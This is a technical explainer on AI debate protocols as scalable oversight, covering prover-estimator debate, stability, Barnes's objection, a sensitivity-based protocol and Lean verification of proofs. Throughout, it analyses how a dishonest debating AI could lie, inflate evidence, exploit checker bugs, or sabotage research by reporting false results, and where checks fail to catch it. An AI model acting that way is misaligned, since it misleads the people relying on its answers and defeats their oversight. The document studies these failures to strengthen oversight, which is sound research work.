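Most arguments are less symmetrical than this. If Alice knows that some subclaims are more doubtful than others, she can exploit Bob if he gives them all the same probability. Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines this requirement for predictions in general. In its example, a program predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years, and a medical board audits it. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which it has received.

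Formally, let o be the real outcome for a person i, and let õ be an outcome that is 1 with the predicted probability p(i). The predictions are outcome indistinguishable, up to ε, if every test A in some chosen class satisfies

|P[A(i, o, p) = 1] − P[A(i, õ, p) = 1]| ≤ ε

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient test, even though it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction the best computationally feasible understanding of the situation.

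In the debate, the correct answers to the subclaims play the role of the outcomes, and Alice plays the role of the board. Her reward in each round depends only on the claims, the answers, Bob's figures and her own choices, so it can serve as a test. If Bob's figures pass all such tests up to an error of δ, her average reward per round is less than 2δ. She can get more only from the draw at the start, where she is rewarded for being right.

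Bob has enough computing power to do this because the amount he needs depends on how complicated Alice's tests are, not on the difficulty of the subclaims. Dwork and colleagues had proved a similar result for tests that are given the prediction for each sampled person. If the tests are circuits of size s, some predictor of size O(s/ε²) passes them all, however complicated the real outcomes are.

The proof for the debate builds Bob's strategy as follows:

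1. Give all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test of Alice's that distinguishes Bob's figures from the correct answers by at least δ.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that would reduce the difference, and repeat.

This method, online gradient descent, needs at most 9 · 2^q/δ² shifts by a standard bound, which is 28,800 for q = 5 and δ = 0.1. Each shift adds one of Alice's tests to Bob's program. If Alice can tell that studies with impossible averages are usually fabricated, and could gain from it, Bob's program will end up making the same check. Any remaining doubt in his figures is about things Alice can't tell either.

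### What the guarantee leaves out

Nobody can run this procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's figures with the correct answers, and computing those may take exponential time. The theorem therefore proves that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but it doesn't give a feasible way to find him. UK AISI believes that the exponential-time step is probably necessary and asks for a proof of this, or for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version.

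In practice, developers would have to train Bob and hope that training finds something as good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, and taking his probabilities from repeated samples or from the probabilities a language model assigns to its next word. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end training of language models with this protocol.

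Bob's size grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims per level. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five subclaims, a billion for ten and 10^18 for twenty. For the review with 25 hospitals, the formula gives about four trillion gates before constant factors, if questions are 1,000 bits long and η is a tenth of the honest reward. This is an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need far fewer. A vote among 600 studies can't be a single step, because Bob would have to assign a probability to each of 2^600 combinations. Alice would have to arrange the studies in small groups, and some groups would have narrower majorities than the whole, such as a group with three positive studies out of five, which has ρ = 3.

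The soundness half also holds only on average over questions. Bob may be badly wrong about one particular drug as long as his errors give Alice no advantage across the whole distribution of questions. Her reward in a single debate is therefore weak evidence about that question, although training on many debates still rewards her for being right.

Bob's strategy may also depend on Alice's. The theorem shows only that, for a given strategy of hers, Bob has one that does well against it. Game theorists call the corresponding outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In any close enough approximation to such an equilibrium, Alice answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε depends on how often her decompositions are stable and solvable. Li and colleagues regard this as a much weaker guarantee than a dominant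 strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does, and expect training to be less stable.

One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as when both are copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

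The theorem treats the judge's verdicts as correct, but another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, for example against claims that sound negative. If Bob predicts the biased verdicts, his estimates may contradict one another, and if he keeps them consistent, he loses when the judge rules. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem.

Even when everything works, the saving is only polynomial. If Bob picked subclaims at random in naive recursive debate, it would take about q^d debates for him to catch a single hidden flaw. Here about ρ^d debates are enough for a useful training signal. At width 5, depth 10 and ρ = 2, that is 1,024 debates for an argument with almost ten million leaves. In general, an argument of this shape with N leaves needs about N^0.43 debates. This is a large saving, but an exponentially long argument would still need exponentially many debates.

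### When a true answer has no stable argument

If the only argument Alice knows for a true answer is unstable, Bob can deny the answer with little penalty, and she may get little or no reward for being right. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) considered what this means for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate, and the intended protocol is prover-estimator debate.

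Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so the safety case compares them with the answers of a computation far too large to run. This computation would expand every branch of every argument and ask a simulated human judge about every leaf. The developers would have to show that debate gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of the computation, and that small perturbations leave most of its answers true. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support the second claim, called stability, and left the space for evidence blank.

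They argue that instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because an unstable question gets no answer instead of a false one. In the protocol as written, though, Alice always gives an answer, so people would have to notice from her low payoff that they shouldn't rely on it.

The theorem gives them a way to do this. If Alice's average payoff is W and Bob is at least as good as the Bob in the theorem, she answers at least a fraction (W − η) · ρ^(d+1) of the questions correctly. In the small review, an average payoff of 0.12 with η = 0.001 would mean at least 95% of her answers are correct. A much lower payoff would show that training had failed to reach the guarantee, but not which answers were wrong.

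The equilibrium result requires stable decompositions on almost every question. With ρ = 2 and d = 2, it guarantees an error rate below 5% only if the decompositions are unstable on at most one question in 800 and unsolvable on at most one in 800. At depth 10, each limit is about one in 200,000. To use the result, developers would need to filter out the unstable questions before training, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

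UK AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, before Alice counts studies, someone has to decide what "works" means. If the drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't prevent heart attacks, choosing the wrong definition ruins the whole review, however many studies there are. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob. UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

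Adding evidence can make an argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that a stable version exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims that people judge. They used a majority-vote method that John von Neumann had devised for correcting errors in computation. Their result used the old definition of stability. Under the new one, Bob may suppose that many pieces of evidence fail together even if they are independent, so stability depends on how many would have to fail for the argument to fail.

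Judges also find it hard to tell whether evidence is independent. Ten studies of a drug may look like ten independent pieces of evidence even when they all reuse the same patients' data. UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by presenting correlated evidence as if it were independent, and that human judges' biases are also correlated.

Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will not need stability, either because they transform unstable computations into stable ones or because they aim only for honesty. An honest Alice would give her best guess even when nobody could establish the correct answer. UK AISI has proposed a first definition of honesty, in which no small program that uses Alice's own heuristics can do much better than chance at distinguishing her correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

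### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the paper's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

One of her two reasons for hope was that the problem might rarely come up in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for anything they know. She thought the people in her physics debates may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

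The other was a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which the debaters could easily locate a flaw, if there were one, from arguments in which they couldn't. A proof that a primality test works can be long and fragile, but mathematicians have concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. They have nothing comparable for a list of intervals that might contain a factor. Prover-estimator debate rejects both kinds of argument if they are too fragile, so it doesn't draw the distinction that Barnes wanted.

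Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, asked her to explain it. He thought the result should change the minds of most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realized that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He also wondered whether she considered the theorem's Bob too inefficient to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

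She is right about those examples. The new protocol covers roughly the robust arguments that she and Christiano already trusted in 2020, and it still doesn't reward true claims whose only known arguments are long and fragile. But naive recursive debate had no defense against a dishonest Alice who splits an easy question into hard subquestions. The theorem shows that Alice gains nothing on average by doing this under the new protocol, and that Bob can respond without solving the subquestions.

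Pfau thinks the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to train with, because he expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to vaguer questions anyway. He suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence would look like in that case.

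Another reader asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes answered that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives the judge evidence about who is dishonest. She read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a conclusion to be no larger than the largest error in its subclaims, which would exclude every argument in which errors add up. The corrected definition lets the error grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the reward shrinks accordingly.

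Irving added that the decomposition must also be solvable. Without this requirement, he wrote, one could make almost any argument stable by re-encoding the computation as a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. A single error would then affect most of the polynomial's values, which would provide plenty of independent evidence. But Alice would have to be able to compute those values.

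## Wide majorities, narrow majorities and proofs: how sensitivity sets the cost of checking

Suppose 99 published papers bear on whether a statistical assumption holds, and people agree to accept it if most of the papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a wrong one. If Alice had said 50 of 99, one wrong paper would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%.

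In October 2026 Li and colleagues built a debate protocol on this difference. It handles the same kind of argument as prover-estimator debate, but Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims instead of estimating probabilities. He then chooses a subclaim at random.

### Measuring sensitivity

Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and answers "true" or "false" to each. An agreed rule M, such as a majority vote, turns her answers into a verdict. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in it would reverse the verdict. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive block. If only 50 papers support the assumption, each of them is a sensitive block by itself.

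Fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is the solution to a linear program. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. Then

fbs = max Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i, the blocks that contain i have a total weight of at most 1

Fractional block sensitivity counts the separate ways errors could overturn the verdict, with the weights of all the blocks that contain a given subclaim adding up to at most 1. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, it would be ordinary block sensitivity, which *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines as the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. The 66 papers contain three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. Fractional weights can use those 15 as well. Suppose the 66 papers are arranged in a circle and each run of 17 neighboring papers gets a weight of 1/17. There are 66 such runs and each paper lies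 in 17 of them, so every paper reaches its limit of 1 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

The same number comes out of a second linear program, called the dual, which takes the checker's side. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0. Then

fbs = min Σ tᵢ, where for every sensitive block B, the subclaims in B have a total weight of at least 1

In the dual program, the weights are amounts of attention, and the goal is to minimize their total while giving every possible fatal set of errors at least one unit. For the 66 papers, 1/17 each is enough, because any fatal set contains at least 17 of them. The total is again 66/17. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. The total for a packing can never exceed the total for a hitting, so since the two totals are equal here, both are the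 best possible.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a drug counts as effective if one large trial is positive and so are at least three of five small ones. Alice says that the large trial and four of the small ones are positive. If she is wrong about the large trial, that error alone is fatal, so the trial needs a weight of 1. Errors about the four small trials are fatal only if there are at least two, so each of these trials needs a weight of only 1/2. The weights add up to 3, so Bob should pick the large trial a third of the time and each of the four small ones a sixth of the time. Whichever fatal errors Alice's answers contain, he has at least a one in three chance of picking one. If he chose evenly among the five, he would find an error about the large trial only one time in five.

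In a conjunction, all q subclaims must be true, so each subclaim is a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1, which gives fbs = q.

### "Some" and "all"

The definition also explains why it is easier to check that something exists than that nothing does. Suppose the rule is "at least one subclaim is true", and Alice says that subclaim 3 is true and the rest are false. Her verdict changes only if subclaim 3 is false and the others are false too, so there is one sensitive block and fbs = 1. If she marks several subclaims as true, they all have to be false for the verdict to change, so there is still only one block.

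The same calculation works for a universal claim that Alice says is false. If she says "All 400 clauses are valid" is false because clause 87 is invalid, the claim can be true only if she is wrong about clause 87. But if she says that all 400 clauses are valid, an error in any one of them would make her wrong, so fbs = 400.

| Alice's position | Answers that matter | fbs |
|---|---|---|
| Some subclaim is true | The ones she marks true, all together | 1 |
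| Not all subclaims are true | The ones she marks false, all together | 1 |
| All q subclaims are true | Each one separately | q |
| None of the q subclaims is true | Each one separately | q |

So by this measure, the distinction between existential and universal claims is the same as the distinction between robust and fragile arguments. An argument is most robust when it supports an existential claim with a witness, and most fragile when it supports a universal claim by listing its cases.

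Low sensitivity makes Alice's answer easy to check, but she still has to know the witness. When fbs is 1 and she has marked a single subclaim as true, Bob focuses entirely on that subclaim, so she can be wrong about the others without losing. The claim that one of ten intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048 also has fbs = 1, but Alice can't say which interval it is.

Her false claim that none of the ten intervals contains a factor has an fbs of 10. In the new protocol, an fbs limit of 4 would end the debate in the first round, before Bob had to choose an interval.

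### The protocol

Everyone agrees in advance on the rule M, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice answers the main question, and each round then goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If the rule M doesn't turn her answers into the verdict she has already given, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If fbs is above ρ, she loses.
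3. Otherwise Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σt. That subclaim and Alice's answer to it go on to the next round.

After d rounds the judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her. M may also reject a split if people can't easily see that the subclaims would settle the claim, and a debater who proposes such a split loses.

With ρ = 4, the narrowest majority Alice may claim is 66 of 99. Sixteen errors are enough to overturn a majority of 65 of 99, and 65/16 is slightly above 4.

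An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits stay within the limit. She passes both checks in each round, and the judge agrees with her at the end.

Now suppose her answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because M would turn a full set of correct answers into the correct verdict, and she would contradict herself. Correcting the answers in B changes her verdict into the true one, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or she would have lost already. Therefore

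P[Bob picks a subclaim in B] = (Σ of tᵢ over B) / (Σ of all tᵢ) ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, one level down. After d levels,

P[Alice loses] ≥ 1/ρ^d

Bob doesn't know which subclaims are in B at any point, so Alice gains nothing by splitting the claim into questions that neither of them can answer. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano trusted large arguments only if random checks would find an error if there were one. The theorem shows how to choose those checks when some subclaims matter more than others.

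### The number of debates

If each paper's support is itself a question about 99 smaller pieces of evidence, and each of those about 99 more, the tree has three levels and 970,299 leaves. The number of debates that Bob needs, on average, to catch one lie is at most:

| How Alice's answers divide at each level | fbs | Debates per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 in favor | 3.9 | about 59 |
| 50 of 99 in favor | 50 | 125,000 |
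| All 99 in favor, and all must be | 99 | 970,299, the size of the whole tree |

Each debate takes one human judgement. Because an honest Alice never loses, people can run many debates on the same question and reject her answer if she loses any of them. For the wide majorities, running 174 debates gives them at least a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

This rule depends on Alice predicting the judge perfectly. If an honest Alice is wrong about one leaf in 100, she has an 83% chance of losing at least one of the 174 debates. People could instead count her losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.7% of debates, and distinguishing that from an honest Alice's 1% with 95% confidence takes almost 3,000 debates. Li and colleagues assume that honest answers are always correct.

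The theorem's bound uses the same ρ at every level, but the proof works one level at a time, which helps when "some" and "all" alternate. For example, suppose Alice claims that the first player can force a win in a game. She names the first player's moves, and Bob follows them and picks only the replies at random. If the game has six turns with ten possible moves on each, the tree has a million leaves. If her claim is false, Bob reaches a losing line that she calls winning in at least one of every 1,000 debates on average.

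The second step of each round could take Bob a lot of computation. The dual program has one unknown for each subclaim but one condition for each sensitive block, and q subclaims can have almost 2^q blocks. With 20 subclaims there can be about a million conditions, and with 99 about 6 × 10^29. If M can be any program, even deciding whether a sensitive block exists is as hard as solving a 3-SAT formula. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule, and for votes and conjunctions Bob can write down the weights without solving the dual program. The vote among 600 drug studies, which was too wide for one step of prover-estimator debate, can therefore be a single step here, in which Bob chooses among the 400 positive studies with equal probability.

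### Improvements on prover-estimator debate

The new bound applies to every question separately, whereas the earlier theorem held only on average. If Alice's answer about a particular drug is false, she loses at least one debate in ρ^d about that drug, whatever she does.

Bob's strategy is also much simpler. He follows the same written procedure against every Alice instead of fitting probabilities to her particular strategy. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice when her answer is true and she has a stable argument, because she wins with certainty. For Bob, it means that his chance of winning comes close to 1 if they repeat the debate often enough. In a single debate, Bob would do better to pick a paper he recognized as fabricated than to choose at random.

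Prover-estimator debate needs stability at the correct answers, which may be unknown. The new protocol instead tests stability at the answers Alice gives. If she loses at that step, people learn that this particular argument was too fragile to check, not that her answer was false.

Alice might avoid that loss by exaggerating, though. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice says so, she loses at once. If she says 66 instead, her main answer is still true, but 16 of the 66 papers she counts don't support the assumption. With three levels, Bob may catch this in only one debate out of 62. In training with single debates, she would do far better by inventing support than by admitting that the majority is narrow. Repeating the debate fixes the incentive only if she has to win nearly all of a few hundred debates to earn her reward. The guarantee that honesty is rewarded covers questions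 with a stable honest argument, and an honest argument by vote isn't stable for this question.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Consider a checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to Alice as much as it likes and may put m questions to the judge, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. The checker combines the judge with an honest Bob, so m includes the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting the judge. If every split in the tree has fbs of at least ρ, and the checker must be right with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the judge's answers are, then

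m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

For the three-level tree of wide majorities and an error rate of 5%, the lower bound is 53 questions. The protocol needs 174, so nobody can improve on it by much more than a factor of three. For the narrow majorities, the lower bound is 112,500 questions.

The proof uses the packing of sensitive blocks. The sensitivities of the levels multiply, so across the whole tree the blocks of leaves have a total weight of at least ρ^d, although no leaf counts more than once. The checker asks only m questions, so for at least one block, the probability that it asks about any leaf in that block is at most m/ρ^d. Suppose a second judge gives the opposite answer to every leaf in that block and agrees with the first judge everywhere else. The correct conclusion is then reversed, but the checker can't detect this unless it asks about a leaf in the block.

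The bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all the leaves of a conjunction contained the same question, a single answer would settle the conjunction. The bound also assumes that the judge is a black box, so that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another.

Real questions often don't satisfy the second assumption. For example, the driving routes from the station to the hospital overlap so much that the junction labels can replace more than 10^16 separate claims with 1,740 checks. The lower bound applies to a particular tree of subclaims, so it doesn't rule out a different argument for the same conclusion.

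Li and colleagues suggest two directions for getting past the bound. Their protocol doesn't use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and a better one might, perhaps by exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power. The other direction is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how much a checker gains by examining the computation itself, but for human judgement this would mean reading the code of a person's mind, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about judges would help. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) assume algebraic structure in the judge's answers for some of their proofs by a single system.

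### Mathematical proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by mid-November three had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. A proof is a conjunction of steps, so one wrong sign can be enough to invalidate it.

Repeatedly halving a proof does not make it stable, even though each split has low sensitivity. Both halves must be correct, so each split is a conjunction of two claims and has fbs = 2, which is lower than for the wide majority. These values multiply across levels, and a proof of T steps needs log₂ T levels of halving, so the total is 2^(log₂ T) = T. For a million steps, Bob would need about a million debates to catch one error, the same as checking every step. Splitting the proof into ten parts at a time gives fewer levels but the same total.

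The reward in prover-estimator debate shrinks just as fast, so an honest Alice with a million-step proof would earn about one two-millionth of a point.

A mathematician may quickly see which half of a proof looks wrong. Barnes wanted a protocol that uses this knowledge, which random choice does not.

The measure also applies to arguments, and a theorem may be true even if a published argument for it is flawed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem another way. Mathematicians can often repair a proof like this. In a debate,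 however, Alice would have lost if Bob had steered her to the faulty passage, even though the classification is true.

### Sending proofs to a computer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean, so that a computer can check it, and to debate the rest. They describe this as an optimistic hope, because it assumes that important questions separate into exact parts, such as proofs, and parts that rest on plenty of noisy evidence.

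Confirming lemmas in Lean could greatly reduce the number of debates needed. Suppose a claim requires 20 lemmas to be true and a majority of 99 papers to support it, and 66 do. Its fbs is 20 + 66/17, or about 23.9. With three levels of such claims, Bob would need about 13,600 debates to catch one lie. If Lean has already confirmed the lemmas, only the papers contribute to the fbs, and he would need about 59 debates.

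Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to write for this to be practical. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Cureton and colleagues' proof of the classification has 43.1 million lines. Smaller projects no longer need a company's support. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

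Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. The ratio of their lengths, called the de Bruijn factor, varies by subject. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) guesses that it is very large in complexity theory, and a reader reported a factor of about 1,000 for some recent formal proofs about Turing machines. The extra length matters less than it would in a debate, because no person reads the steps of a formal proof.

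Checking is fast by comparison. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checking program accepted all 175,187 files of the proof's first version in less than 28 minutes. Compiling such a proof from its source takes more equipment. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

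### What people still have to check

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

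Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is weaker than it looks is more dangerous in a debate, because Alice can prove it and then claim something stronger. Such mismatches are common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems.

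The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already checked its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the one in Mathlib.

The classification was harder because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He wrote that the best evidence for the statement was that the code proves it. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the theorem would probably be false and have no proof. The proof is good evidence if the definitions come from a team that wants the right theorem, but weaker evidence if they come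 from a debater who can adjust them until the proof works.

The definitions also form a conjunction, since one wrong definition can change the theorem. But 5,600 lines is small compared with 43.1 million, and short enough for the full-transcript protocol, in which the judge would only have to compare one disputed definition with a textbook. The Lean proposal therefore works best with full-transcript debate.

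The definitions also need a library that people trust. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

A dishonest Alice might also look for a bug in the checker. In 2026, Lean had a bug that affected its soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. Readers of the Computational Complexity post thought that such bugs show up only when someone is looking for them, but training a system to win debates could amount to looking for them. A defense would involve checks like those on the Riemann hypothesis proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities exported that proof to a passive file, so that no code hidden in the source could interfere, and ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs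 that they never accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent.

With those precautions, the mathematical half of the proposal looks practical in 2026, at least for subjects whose basic definitions are already in Mathlib. But Lean can't help with a conjunction of human judgements, because no formal proof can establish, for example, that an inspector was careful. Suppose a power plant is safe only if each of 40 systems is sound, and each system has 40 critical parts, each with 40 inspection reports, all of which must be reliable. Bob needs up to 64,000 debates to catch one false report. The plant may well be safe, and 64,000 reports are few enough for Alice to list and Bob to read, though Li and colleagues would say that people should distrust such an argument because it depends on every one of its fuzzy judgements. Once the list of reports is too long to write out, neither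 protocol can feasibly confirm the claim, even if every report is reliable.

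## Computations that one prover can justify alone

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob never has to know whether Alice's answers are true. If the rule M is simple, the judge could therefore do Bob's job with an ordinary computer, so some questions may not require a second AI system.

Chen, Kalai and Xi explored this possibility in July 2026 in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate assumes two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. This objection is serious for doubly-efficient debate, where Bob has to redo Alice's whole computation. If he is too weak to do that, or gains nothing by reporting what he finds, her false step goes unchallenged. The objection matters less for the protocol of Li and colleagues, where Bob needs little ability.

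Suppose a program visits the websites of a country's 1,000 largest towns, counts how many publish their council's minutes, and answers "yes" if more than half do. Only 400 do, but Alice reports "yes". A checker, meaning a person with a computer, has time to visit only a few of the websites. Each visit is a query to an oracle, just as a question to a human judge would be.

### Why the classic result needs readable code

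A single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. This is the theorem IP = PSPACE. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic by representing "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, and replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The arithmetic expressions agree with the logical ones at 0 and 1, but are also defined at every other number.

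Suppose Alice claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, when it is true for only three. The checker asks her how many values of y work for each x. The true answer is the line x + 1, which gives one for x = 0 and two for x = 1. To reach a total of four, Alice has to give a different line, such as 2x + 1. The checker picks a random number, say x = 5, where Alice's line gives 11. The checker then writes "x or y" as x + y − xy, sets x = 5, and adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1. The sum is 5 + 1 = 6, so Alice is lying. Two different lines meet at most once, so almost any number would have exposed her. With more variables, Alice and the checker repeat this for each variable, and the checker evaluates the whole formula only once, at the end.

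The checker could work out "5 or y" because it could read the formula. Suppose that part of the formula is instead a person's opinion about whether a contract is fair, where x represents whether the contract includes clause 12. A person can judge the contract with or without the clause, but can't judge a contract in which x is 5. The checker also can't convert the person's judgement into arithmetic, because there is no code for it.

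A result relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. If the oracle's answers are random, the two classes differ with probability one, according to a 1994 result cited by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). The 2018 theorem about debate does relativize. Alice and Bob take turns filling in ordinary values, so the judge is left with an ordinary question that a person can answer. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that the alignment team at UK AISI considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

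No single-prover method can work for every computation of this kind. Barbara and colleagues proved that with a random oracle, some computations of t steps require the checker to make a number of queries proportional to t. This holds even if the prover and checker can exchange many messages and the checker only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

Suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 towns publish their minutes, but one doesn't. Twenty random look-ups would find the exception only 2% of the time. In doubly-efficient debate, the opposing debater, Bob, would point out that town. A single prover has no opponent to do this, so the computation or the oracle must meet some extra condition. Chen and colleagues found two that are enough.

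### Computations that survive some wrong answers

A computation with ℓ queries is ε-robust if changing up to εℓ of the answers never changes its output. When a changed answer leads the program to make a different query next, the correct answer to that new query doesn't count as a change.

In the example, Alice needs 501 towns and has 400, so her record must contain at least 101 false answers. The computation tolerates 100 errors out of 1,000, which makes ε = 0.1. The simplest protocol then works like this:

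1. Alice runs the program, makes all 1,000 look-ups and records every query and answer. She hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single short string is left. She sends this string, the root of a hash tree, to the checker.
2. Alice proves that she has a record that matches the root and that, given the answers in it, the program makes exactly the recorded queries and outputs "yes".
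3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, here 20, and Alice reveals them.
4. The checker looks up those 20 answers and accepts if they all match.

To reveal an entry, Alice sends it with about ten hashes, which the checker uses to recompute the root. She cannot change an entry after step 1 unless she can find two inputs with the same hash.

Step 2 uses a protocol by Joe Kilian, which builds on the PCP theorem. Such methods fail when the computation consults an oracle, but here the record already contains the oracle's answers, so the protocol only has to handle an ordinary program running on ordinary data. Alice has to show that she has the record itself, because a root is so short that many records would match it. The spot checks test whether the recorded answers are true.

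If more than a tenth of the answers are false, the chance that 20 checks miss them all is at most 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 44 checks the chance falls below 1%, even if the program makes a million look-ups. If no more than a tenth are false, the program's output is correct anyway. By the general theorem, an honest Alice always convinces the checker, and a dishonest one succeeds at most half the time, as long as she is limited to polynomial time and cannot find hash collisions.

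The definition requires robustness on every input, which a majority vote doesn't have. In another country, 499 of the 1,000 towns might publish their minutes, and Alice could then produce a false "yes" with two lies. People could instead require her to prove that at least 600 towns do. She would then need at least 100 false answers to produce a "yes" when the true number is 500 or fewer. However, she could no longer confirm a true "yes" when the number is 550.

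*How to Avoid Debate* also gives protocols that work even if Alice is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. They use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a checker reads a few positions of a long record and rejects it if it is far from every acceptable record. These proofs normally assume a fixed record that the checker can read directly, but here Alice holds the record and could invent each entry when the checker asks for it. If the program's queries don't depend on earlier answers, she can prove separately that the queries she reveals are the right ones.

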